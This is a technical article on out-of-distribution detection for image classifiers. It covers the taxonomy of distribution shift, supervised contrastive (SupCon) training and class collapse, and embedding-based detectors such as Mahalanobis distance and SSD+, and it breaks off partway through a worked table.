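# Out-of-distribution detection with supervised contrastive embeddings, and how it differs from accuracy under subpopulation shift

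## Distribution shift and the two tasks it creates

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie, which it should reject rather than label as a dish. One way to prepare a neural network for this task is supervised contrastive training, which teaches it to place inputs of the same class close together and inputs of different classes far apart, so that an input far from every known class stands out.

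Subpopulation shift is a related problem in which the test data contain the same kinds of inputs as the training data, but in different proportions. If a group that was rare in training becomes common, a model that did badly on that group will make many more mistakes. Subpopulation shift and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection both involve distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, and the literature on both uses the label "OOD".

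### A bird classifier and three changes in its data

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. In a modern image classifier, most of the computation happens in the encoder, which turns an image into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) called the image's embedding. Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, writes the encoder as a function $\Phi$ and the embedding of an input $x$ as $\Phi(x)$. The simplest way to get a label from an embedding is a linear layer, which computes $W\Phi(x)+b$. This gives one number per label, and the classifier picks the label with the largest number.

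*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset whose only labels are "waterbird" and "landbird". Each image shows a bird cut from an existing photograph collection and pasted onto a new background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A model that used only the background would classify about 95% of the training images correctly.

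Once in use, the classifier might receive a blurred picture of a gull at sea, taken through a smeared lens. The picture looks unlike the training photographs, but the bird is still a waterbird, and a good system classifies it as one. This is covariate shift, a change in how inputs look while the classes stay the same.

Suppose the classifier moves to a region where half of the waterbirds stand on land, compared with one in twenty in training. The training set already had 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, so one more would not show that anything had changed. This is subpopulation shift, because only the proportions have changed. A good system has no reason to flag any of these birds as out-of-distribution. It should label them correctly, which it can do only if it learned to tell the birds apart and not just the backgrounds.

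Finally, someone uploads a picture of a frog. Both of the classifier's labels are wrong, and improving its accuracy on birds would not make either one right. This is semantic shift, in which an input belongs to a class that was absent from training. A good system flags the picture and withholds a label, or sends the picture to a person.

### P, Q and support

The training distribution $P$ gives the probabilities with which images $X$ and labels $Y$ occur together in the source of the training data. The test distribution $Q$ gives the corresponding probabilities for the data in use. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that can occur under it.

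Covariate shift means that $P(X) \neq Q(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X) = Q(Y \mid X)$, so the distribution of images changes but any given image keeps its correct label. For semantic shift, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, require that the training data and the shifted data share no labels. Yang and colleagues give the formula $P(Y) \neq Q(Y)$, which is too broad on its own because it would also hold if waterbirds merely became more common relative to landbirds. Their text excludes that case by requiring that OOD samples share no labels with the training data.

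For subpopulation shift, Zhai uses the support: the support of $Q$ lies inside the support of $P$. In terms of probabilities, any set of inputs that has probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. Sagawa and colleagues work with a more concrete version, in which $P$ is a mixture of $m$ groups,

$$P = \sum_{g=1}^{m} p_g P_g, \qquad Q = \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g .$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution within group $g$, and the weights $p_g$ and $q_g$ each add up to one. Only the weights differ between training and test. This satisfies Zhai's condition if every group has some weight in training, because a set of images with probability zero under $P$ then has probability zero in each group, and so in any mixture of the groups. Zhai's condition is broader, since it allows any reweighting of the training inputs, whether or not anyone has sorted them into groups.

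By these definitions, subpopulation shift is a special case of covariate shift, and Zhai treats it as one. The other case in Zhai's scheme is domain generalisation, where $Q$ may contain inputs from outside the support of $P$. The blurred gull is an example of domain generalisation if the source of the training data never produces blurred pictures, but if it produces a few, a run of blurred gulls is subpopulation shift because only the proportions have changed. The classification therefore depends on the training data as much as on the change itself. It is still useful to keep "covariate shift" for changes in appearance and "subpopulation shift" for changes in proportions, and most of the detection literature uses "covariate shift" in that narrower way.

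### Two tasks, stated formally

Detection asks for a rule that looks at one input and decides whether it came from $P$. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detection methods, write the rule as

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \ (\text{flag}) & \text{if } S(x) \geq \lambda \\ 0 \ (\text{accept}) & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

where $S(x)$ is a score for how anomalous the input is and $\lambda$ is a threshold. The detector's builder normally has examples from $P$ only. As *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) sets out the problem, the OOD distribution appears for the first time at test.

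Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and supplied one. A distribution is OOD relative to $P$ if there are regions that hold arbitrarily close to all of its probability and practically none of $P$'s. Frogs qualify, because a region containing every picture labelled "frog" holds all of the frog distribution and none of the bird distribution. A new mix of the same four bird groups can never qualify, because every region with some probability under the new mix also had some under the old one. Subpopulation shift therefore produces no OOD data under this definition. The learnability paper shows a related limit on detection, which is that perfect detection is impossible in general when the supports of the two distributions overlap.

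As the goal of detection Zhang and colleagues take the open space risk, adapted from earlier work on classifiers that must handle unknown classes. Let $a_{\text{OOD}}$ and $a_{\text{ID}}$ be the probabilities that the detector accepts an OOD input and an in-distribution (ID) input, one that comes from $P$. The risk is

$$R_O = \frac{a_{\text{OOD}}}{a_{\text{OOD}} + a_{\text{ID}}} .$$

This measure falls as the detector accepts fewer OOD inputs. It is a poor target on its own, because a detector that accepted only one narrow type of gull photograph would score a perfect zero while flagging nearly every legitimate bird photograph as OOD. In practice, researchers use measures that also count these false alarms.

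Generalisation asks for something else, a classifier $f$ with a low error on $Q$ although its training data came from $P$. With $\ell$ as the loss, a number that says how wrong a prediction is, the target is

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell(f(x), y) .$$

This quantity splits into the error on the training sample, the gap between that error and the error on fresh data from $P$, and the gap $R_Q(f) - R_P(f)$ that the shift adds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that classical learning theory controls only the second part. Nothing bounds the third unless $P$ and $Q$ have some known relation. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) likewise states that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, so any result in this area rests on an assumption about the type and degree of shift.

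Subpopulation shift supplies such an assumption, and a strong one. If $Q$ is a re-mixture of known groups, then $R_Q(f)$ is a weighted average of the errors on the separate groups. The least favourable mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest error, so

$$\max_Q R_Q(f) = \max_g R_g(f),$$

where $R_g(f)$ is the error on group $g$. A model that does well on its worst group does well under every possible mix. This is why work on subpopulation shift reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

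Worst-group accuracy can be far below average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet50, on Waterbirds by minimising the average loss, as is standard. The model fitted the training set perfectly. On test images, it reached 97.3% average accuracy, with the groups weighted as in training, but only 60.0% on its worst group. Both figures describe the same model, under different mixtures of the same four groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) calls Waterbirds a popular benchmark for this type of shift. In its test set, unlike in the training set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

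A detector may refuse an input, whereas a classifier under the generalisation task must label every input it receives. The detector's score also does not depend on which label a classifier would have given.

### What "OOD" refers to

The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers both tasks, and authors disagree on its limits. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticise the common practice of defining OOD data as data from any different distribution. They separate four meanings (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

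Later work supports the complaint. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) counts any difference between training and test distributions as OOD and divides it into covariate and semantic shift. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, places unseen classes under "OOD generalization", although a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot generalise to a class missing from the list. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey on predicting how road users will move, separates detection from generalisation but notes that some works use the two terms interchangeably. The meaning of "semantic shift" also varies. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, it means a change in a hidden nuisance factor, instruction or mechanism, which need not involve a new class.

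Most research on OOD detection uses a narrow definition, in which an input is OOD only if its class was absent from training. Yang and colleagues say that for most machine-learning tasks, the "distribution" in OOD detection should mean the distribution of labels. This makes the task the same as open set recognition, an older name for classifying known classes while rejecting unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues follow this rule in their OpenOOD benchmark, so a blurry picture of a dog is still in-distribution for a classifier trained on dogs. Their formal definition would count that picture as OOD if the training distribution contained no blurred pictures, but the benchmark uses labels to determine which inputs are OOD.

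The narrow reading has the practical advantage that the label list usually settles whether an image is OOD. Changes in brightness are harder to classify, as an experiment in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows. A network classified small photographs of animals and vehicles with 93.7% accuracy. As the researchers brightened the test images step by step, accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, with no clear point at which the images became OOD. Even under the narrow reading, some cases remain doubtful, such as whether an image of a dog that has lost nearly all its detail should still carry the label "dog".

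Anthony and colleagues object that the narrow reading fails in high-risk settings. They work partly with photographs of skin lesions, where ink marks or colour charts can appear in the frame, and they argue that a covariate shift can hide or distort the cues on which a diagnosis depends. A correct answer is then luck, and the system should flag the image even though the list of possible diagnoses has not changed. For the bird classifier, the equivalent is a blur so heavy nobody could tell a gull from a crow. Yang and colleagues largely concede the point. They offer a second definition, under which detection looks for inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize", and name medical images as a case where a cautious system might reject anything unlike its training data. On this view, what to reject depends partly on the application and cannot be settled from $P$ and $Q$ alone.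 Most detection benchmarks nonetheless use unseen classes.

On any of these readings, being OOD is different from being misclassified. Guérin and colleagues prefer to judge a safety monitor by whether it catches the classifier's errors, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. In the bird example, a classifier that labels a sharp photograph of a duck in a forest as a landbird has made an error, but the photograph is in-distribution, so an OOD detector is correct to accept it.

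## How supervised contrastive training arranges the embedding space

A detector that works from embeddings can flag the frog picture only if the encoder places frogs apart from birds. This placement depends largely on the training loss. Most classifiers learn from a loss on their predicted labels. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) proposed a loss, now usually called SupCon, that acts directly on the embeddings.

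### One training step

A single step goes as follows, with the sizes that Khosla and colleagues used:

1. The training program draws a batch of $N$ labelled images and makes two randomly altered copies of each, for example by cropping, flipping or changing the colours. These copies are the image's two views. The batch now has $2N$ views, and each view keeps the label of its image.
2. The encoder turns each view into a vector of 2,048 numbers and scales it to length one.
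3. A small extra network, the projection head, turns that vector into a shorter one of 128 numbers, again scaled to length one.
4. Each view in turn serves as the anchor. Every other view with the anchor's label is a positive, and every view with a different label is a negative.
5. The program computes the loss, which is low when anchors are much more similar to their positives than to their negatives. It then works out how each weight in the encoder and the projection head affects the loss, changes the weights slightly to lower it, and moves on to the next batch.

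Because the vectors are scaled to length one, they all lie on the surface of a sphere and differ only in direction. The similarity of two vectors is their dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

After training, Khosla and colleagues discard the projection head, freeze the encoder, and train a linear classifier on its embeddings. Large batches improve training because they provide more comparisons for each anchor. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Khosla and colleagues used batches of up to 6,144 images. In a batch of that size, an anchor has about 13 positives on average, namely the other view of its own image and two views each of six other images.

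### The formula and one anchor worked by hand

The SupCon loss for a batch is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \in I} \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log w_{ip}, \qquad w_{ip} = \frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} e^{s_{ia}/\tau}} .$$

- $I$ is the set of all $2N$ views, $i$ is the current anchor and $\ell_i$ is its loss.
- $s_{ip}$ is the cosine between the anchor's vector and that of the positive $p$, both taken after the projection head, and $s_{ia}$ is the anchor's cosine with any other view $a$.
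- $P(i)$ is the set of the anchor's positives and $|P(i)|$ is their number. (This $P$ has nothing to do with the training distribution $P$.)
- $A(i)$ is the set of all views except the anchor, so it includes both positives and negatives.
- $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive number that the experimenter chooses.

The fraction $w_{ip}$ is the positive's share of the anchor's total similarity to the rest of the batch. The loss averages the negative logarithm of this share over each anchor's positives, then sums over all anchors.

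Suppose a batch has just two photographs, a gull over water and a crow over water, and so four views. Take one gull view as the anchor. Its only positive is the other gull view, at a cosine of 0.8. One of the crow views is a crop that shows mostly water, and its cosine with the anchor is 0.7. The other shows mostly the crow, and its cosine is −0.2. At a temperature of 0.1 the anchor's loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + e^{7} + e^{-2}} = -\log \frac{2981}{2981 + 1097 + 0.14} \approx 0.31 .$$

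At a temperature of 0.5, the same three cosines give

$$-\log \frac{e^{1.6}}{e^{1.6} + e^{1.4} + e^{-0.4}} = -\log \frac{4.95}{4.95 + 4.06 + 0.67} \approx 0.67 .$$

The embeddings are identical in the two calculations, so losses at different temperatures say nothing about which network is better.

The position of the average greatly affects accuracy. When Khosla and colleagues averaged the positives' shares before taking the logarithm, ResNet-50 reached 67.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.7% for the formula above. Later work does not always distinguish the two versions. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a detector with what they call SupCon but print the formula with the average inside the logarithm.

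### What the temperature changes

The temperature controls how the loss divides its push among the negatives. *Dynamically Scaled Temperature in Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2023) gives the share of a negative with cosine $s_{ij}$ as

$$r(s_{ij}) = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)},$$

where the sum runs over the negatives. For the gull anchor at a temperature of 0.1, the watery crop of the crow gets 99.99% of the push and the other crop gets almost none. At 0.5 they get 86% and 14%. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives that the network finds hardest to tell from the anchor.

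Khosla and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.1 worked best for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and put the benefit of a well-chosen temperature at nearly 3%. Very low temperatures made training numerically unstable. The best value also depends on the setting. *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck* (2026) tried six temperatures in distillation, where a small network learns from a large one. It used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. As the temperature rose from 0.05 to 1.0, the number of dimensions the embeddings effectively used rose steadily from about 16 to about 32, and the accuracy of a classifier trained on them rose from 24% to 34%. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to low temperatures squeezing the 100 classes into too few dimensions. These accuracies are low for CIFAR-100, so the result may not carry over to full-size networks, but it shows that classes can be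 clustered too tightly.

### What other training methods keep and discard

The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy and SupCon both use a softmax, but cross-entropy compares an image's embedding with one learned weight vector per class, while SupCon compares it with the embeddings of other images. Only features that help separate the labels lower the cross-entropy loss, so the network can discard other features without increasing it.

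Each image contributes separately to the cross-entropy loss, but SupCon compares images in pairs, so one wrong label affects many pairs. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) showed the effect in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* by randomly changing some of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As they changed more labels, the number of updates a ResNet-18 network needed to fit them all grew roughly in proportion under cross-entropy, but faster than that under SupCon. Once they had changed more than 80% of the labels, SupCon training could no longer fit them.

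Label-free contrastive training does without labels altogether. In SimCLR, the best-known version, an anchor's only positive is the other view of the same image, and every other view in the batch is a negative. MoCo (Momentum Contrast) has the same aim but gets its negatives differently, as Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) explain in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*. It uses two encoders. Ordinary training updates the first, while the second changes slowly, as a running average of the first:

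$$\theta_k' = m\,\theta_k + (1-m)\,\theta_q .$$

Here $\theta_q$ and $\theta_k$ are the weights of the first and second encoder, and Keshtmand and colleagues set $m$ to 0.999. The negatives come from a queue of the second encoder's recent outputs, which holds 4,096 in their experiments, so the number of negatives no longer depends on the batch size.

The batch with one gull and one crow gives the same loss under SupCon and SimCLR because no two photographs share a label. The losses differ if we add one view of a second gull. Suppose its cosine similarity with the anchor is 0.6 and the temperature is 0.1. SimCLR treats this view as a negative, which receives 27% of the push away from the anchor. To lower the loss, the network has to use something that distinguishes one gull from another, such as pose, plumage or the light on the water. SupCon treats the view as a positive. The first positive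 has 67% of the total similarity and the second gull has 9%. Because the loss is lowest when all positives have equal shares, SupCon pulls the second gull in strongly and pushes the first positive out slightly. The network can lower the SupCon loss by ignoring whatever distinguishes the two gulls.

Adding same-class images as positives improves classification considerably. Khosla and colleagues trained on ImageNet with different limits on the number of positives per anchor. Accuracy was 69.3% with one positive, which makes the method equivalent to SimCLR. It rose to 76.6% with three positives and 78.5% with no limit.

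Labels also mostly remove a temperature problem that affects label-free training. A low temperature makes the loss push hardest on the negatives nearest the anchor, and without labels many of these are images of the anchor's own class. A high temperature pushes them away less strongly but spreads the embeddings less evenly, according to *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022). *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) calls this the uniformity-tolerance dilemma and attributes it to a loss that pushes all images apart regardless of what they show.

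Both kinds of contrastive training also reward the network for ignoring whatever differs between two views of one image. If the random alterations change colours, for example, the network learns to rely less on colour.

### The minimum of the loss

Graf and colleagues worked out which arrangement of embeddings gives the lowest possible SupCon loss. They proved that two conditions must hold. All training images of a class have the same embedding, and the resulting $K$ class points form a regular simplex, which means that they are centred on the origin and every pair is equally far apart. The cosine between any two class points is then

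$$-\frac{1}{K-1} .$$

Two classes sit at opposite ends of the sphere, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron. The cosine between any two class points is −0.11 with ten classes and −0.01 with 100, so the points are almost at right angles. Researchers call the shrinking of each class to a point "class collapse". They use "neural collapse" for a trained classifier approaching the whole arrangement, including last-layer weights that line up with the class points.

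The proof assumes classes of equal size, vectors with at least $K-1$ dimensions, and an encoder flexible enough to produce any arrangement. It must cover all possible batches together, because a single batch with an uneven mix of classes can have a different best arrangement.

At the minimum, an anchor with $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives has a loss of

$$\log\left(n_+ + n_- \exp\left(-\frac{K}{(K-1)\,\tau}\right)\right).$$

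The exponential is tiny at the usual temperatures, so the minimum loss is roughly $\log n_+$. With 13 positives that is about 2.6, so a SupCon loss well above zero doesn't necessarily mean that training has failed. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), which uses SupCon to tell targets from acoustic mimics, recommends judging progress by how far the loss is above this minimum.

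Collapse does not depend on the exact form of the loss. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that collapse also minimises a variant that uses labels only to remove same-class images from the negatives. Nothing in that variant directly pulls two gull images together, but they still end up at the same point because that position best separates both from the other classes.

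Without labels the minimum is very different. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare the two using earlier results. For two gulls and two crows, SupCon's minimum puts both gulls at one end of the sphere and both crows at the other. The label-free minimum is a tetrahedron, with the gulls as far from each other as from the crows. Lee and colleagues then studied a weighted mixture of the two losses. For $m$ classes with $n$ images each, they proved that the best arrangement always lies on a path between these extremes. A single number $\delta$ from 0 to 1 gives the position on the path, and two images of the same class have a cosine of

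$$1 - \delta^2\,\frac{mn}{mn-1} .$$

This equals 1 at $\delta = 0$, which is collapse, and equals the cosine between images of different classes at $\delta = 1$. With suitable weights, the best arrangement falls between these two cases, so images in the same class spread out somewhat but stay closer to each other than to images of other classes. The theorem assumes almost as many dimensions as there are training images, which is unrealistic, but Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with fewer dimensions.

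### How close real training comes

Graf and colleagues also proved that the same arrangement of embeddings minimizes both cross-entropy and SupCon if the length of the embeddings is bounded. Any difference between the two in practice must therefore come from how training proceeds. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 reached a SupCon loss of 824.73 after 100,000 updates and 824.52 after 500,000, compared with a theoretical minimum of 824.49. The cross-entropy network's loss was still about three times its minimum at both points. This comparison is only suggestive because the two losses have different scales, but the angles between embeddings support it. SupCon's class averages were closer to a regular simplex, and its image embeddings lay closer to their class average.

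The SupCon network could not have formed the full simplex, because the last step of a standard ResNet replaces negative numbers with zero, and two vectors without negative entries cannot have a negative cosine. The simplex requires a cosine of −0.11 between classes on CIFAR-10, where the shortfall was visible, and −0.01 on CIFAR-100, where it was not.

Graf and colleagues left out the projection head used in ordinary SupCon training. The loss acts on the head's output, so the classes collapse there. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, argue that standard practice loses this geometry by discarding the head and training a linear layer on the encoder's output. They also argue that cross-entropy falls short of this geometry because it can lower the loss by lengthening vectors without improving the angles between them. With the head discarded, a detector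 that reads the encoder's output may be working with classes that are less collapsed than the theory describes.

Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022), in *Is it all a cluster game?*, measured the clusters in that output. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with SupCon, cross-entropy and SimCLR. For each class they compared $d_{\text{own}}$, the distances between its own images, with $d_{\text{other}}$, the distances to images of the nearest other class:

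$$\frac{d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{own}}}{\max(d_{\text{other}},\, d_{\text{own}})} .$$

A value near 1 means a tight, isolated cluster, and a value below zero means the class overlaps its neighbour. Separation rose fastest and highest under SupCon. Cross-entropy also produced fairly distinct clusters, while SimCLR improved little after the start of training. Frogs, automobiles and trucks separated well, but cats and dogs had the worst clusters under all three methods.

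They also ran k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points without using labels, on the SupCon embeddings. With ten groups, about 90% of the images in a group belonged to the same class. The clusters were well spread out and differed in size. The largest radius was almost 2.5 times the smallest, where a cluster's radius is the distance from its centre that covers 95% of its training images.

### Two opposed predictions for detection

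This geometry gives a reason to expect good detection. If ten classes occupy ten small patches of a sphere in 128 dimensions, almost all of the sphere is empty. A random direction in that many dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given class point, with a cosine that rarely falls outside −0.2 to 0.2. Embeddings of known classes have cosines close to 1 with their own class point, so a detector could easily tell them apart from random directions. CIDER, a later training method designed for detection, builds on this idea and explicitly rewards tight classes that are far apart.

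An encoder computes the embeddings of unseen inputs from the features it learned for the known classes, so these embeddings do not point in random directions. This is a weakness for out-of-distribution detection because no term in the SupCon loss controls where inputs from unseen classes are placed. For example, if birds are a known class, frogs are not, and the encoder has learned to ignore the features that distinguish them, frog embeddings will fall among the bird embeddings.

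Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate the problem using inputs with only two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two classes that differ only in $x_1$. A network trained only on the labels can ignore $x_2$ and still classify perfectly. If it does, a point with an ordinary $x_1$ but an $x_2$ far outside the training data gets the same embedding as an ordinary training point, so no score computed from the embedding can distinguish them. Label-free contrastive training requires the network to tell individual points apart, which makes the embedding sensitive to both coordinates and the unusual point detectable.

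Instead of SupCon, Winkens and colleagues used SimCLR's loss first and then SimCLR's loss and cross-entropy together, so their network had to distinguish images of the same class as well as classify them. SupCon does not reward distinguishing images of the same class. At its minimum, two training points with the same label have the same embedding whatever their values of $x_2$, so the toy argument applies to SupCon at least as strongly as to cross-entropy. This does not prove that SupCon detectors must fail, because collapse concerns only the training images. A network can map all the training images of a class to one point and still respond to an extreme $x_2$ absent from the training data, although the loss does not reward that response.

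An experiment by Winkens and colleagues supports both predictions to some extent. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 and tested whether the networks could detect images from CIFAR-10, which shares no classes with it. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random image from an unseen class as more anomalous than a random image from a known class. Plain cross-entropy scored 63.9%. They then separately added the SimCLR loss and label smoothing, which changes the training targets so that each class clusters more tightly. The additions scored 74.1% and 72.1% on their own and 78.3% together, so the detector gained from both tighter classes and richer features.

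Winkens and colleagues also retrained each network five times from different random starting points. When they trained on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 as the unseen set, the rank the detector gave an unseen image varied about twice as much between runs for plain cross-entropy as for the full method. They suspect that a network trained only on labels learns the features needed for detection by chance.

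Class collapse may also harm rare subgroups within a class and make embeddings less reusable for new tasks. Well-separated clusters turned out to be a poor predictor of detection performance. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues used their networks as detectors, SimCLR was best at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, even though its classes overlapped. With the two datasets swapped, cross-entropy was best.

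## From an embedding to a decision to flag an input

The encoder turns the frog picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. To decide whether to flag the picture, a detector compares this embedding with those of the training images. It can do this in several reasonable ways, which can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders.

Much of the work happens before any new image arrives. The detector's builder runs the training images through the finished encoder and stores their embeddings, or a summary such as class averages. The builder also scores some known-class images that played no part in training, and chooses a threshold $\lambda$ that most of them stay below. A new image $x$ then goes through four steps:

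1. The encoder computes the embedding $\Phi(x)$.
2. The detector scales it to length one, which gives $z = \Phi(x)/\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert$.
3. The detector compares $z$ with the stored data and computes a score $S(x)$.
4. If $S(x) \geq \lambda$, the detector flags the image. Otherwise it accepts the image, and the classifier's label stands.

Many papers use the negative of this score, so that a high value means a normal input.

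### Which vector to compare

SupCon training produces two vectors for each image, the encoder's output and the projection head's shorter output. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compared them on a network trained on ImageNet and found that the encoder's output gave better detection on all four out-of-distribution test sets. They suggest this is probably because the encoder's 2,048 numbers preserve more information than the head's 128. Class collapse should also be strongest in the head's output.

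Scaling embeddings to length one matters even more. In the same study, it cut the share of unseen-class images that passed as known by 61 percentage points, at a threshold that accepted 95% of known-class images. Known-class images tend to have longer embeddings than unseen ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 30 degrees are farther apart (5.2) than two vectors of length 3 at a right angle (4.2).

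After scaling, it makes no difference whether a detector uses distances or cosines. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, give the relation

$$\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(z_1, z_2)},$$

so a smaller distance always means a larger cosine.

### Mahalanobis distance and SSD+

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from an average, relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used it to build a detector for ordinary classifiers. Their method computes the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how embeddings vary around their own class mean:

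$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top .$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$ and $N$ is the total. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$S(x) = \min_c M_c(z), \qquad M_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

Suppose a class has its mean at $(0,0)$, with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The points $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are at Euclidean distances of 2 and 1 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are $2^2/4 = 1$ and $1^2/0.25 = 4$. A detector that flags Euclidean distances above 1.5 would flag only $(2,0)$, and one that flags squared Mahalanobis distances above 2 would flag only $(0,1)$.

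The score assumes that each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and that all the clouds have the same covariance, or shape. Lee and colleagues argue that this is plausible because such classes lead to class probabilities of the softmax form that a classifier uses. The argument is weak, since a softmax classifier can also work well on embeddings with other shapes. They also found that choosing the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the classifier itself. That result supports using the means to summarize the classes, but detection depends more on the edges of each cloud.

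Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on the embeddings of each class and rejected the Gaussian assumption. With many images per class, such a test can detect departures too small to stop the Mahalanobis score from ranking inputs well. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced a more practical problem to differences in the lengths of the embeddings, which Lee and colleagues had not normalized. Scaling each embedding to length one consistently improved the score across 44 models.

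The method of Lee and colleagues also alters each input slightly in the direction that lowers its distance, and combines scores from several layers using weights learned from validation samples. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and photographs of house numbers as the unseen data, the plain score caught 54.5% of the unseen images while accepting 95% of the known ones, and the full method caught 96.4%. A result reported for "Mahalanobis" therefore depends heavily on which version the researchers ran.

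*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) applied the distance to contrastive embeddings without these additions. SSD+, the version for labelled data, trains the encoder with a supervised contrastive loss, scales its outputs to length one and computes Mahalanobis distances. The loss printed in the paper has the average inside the logarithm, a form that Khosla and colleagues found gave lower accuracy.

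As published, SSD+ uses the labels only in training. Its detector fits one mean and one covariance matrix to the whole training set, because a single cluster worked best on the encoder's final output. But Sun and colleagues describe SSD+ as fitting a Gaussian to each class. The name therefore refers to two procedures, which can give different scores for the same embedding.

Both procedures invert a covariance matrix, which is numerically unstable when the data vary little in some directions. Class collapse makes this worse for the version with class means. If every training image's embedding equaled its class mean, $\Sigma$ would be zero and have no inverse.

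### Correcting for directions shared by all classes

The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over directions, and each direction contributes its squared offset divided by its variance. For known-class inputs, each contribution averages about 1, whether or not the direction helps to tell known from unseen classes. If only a few directions help, the combined contributions of the others can therefore hide the difference between known and unseen classes.

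Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, observed this with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unseen data. The unseen images were clearly farther away in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but about as far away as known images in the rest. To remove the shared part, they proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance,

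$$S(x) = \min_c\,\bigl[M_c(z) - M_0(z)\bigr],$$

where $M_0$ is the squared distance computed from the mean and covariance of the whole training set, ignoring labels. Apart from constants, this compares how probable the embedding is under its best-fitting class with how probable it is under the training data as a whole. In the CIFAR experiment, the correction raised AUROC from about 75% to 81%.

For example, suppose the classes differ only in their first coordinate. Within a class, both coordinates have a variance of 1. Over the whole training set, the first has a variance of 10 and the second still has a variance of 1. Take a class whose mean is at $(0,0)$, which is also the overall mean, and suppose it is the nearest class to both of the following points:

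| Point | Distance to class, $M_c$ | Distance to all data, $M_0$ | Relative distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $(3,0)$ | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
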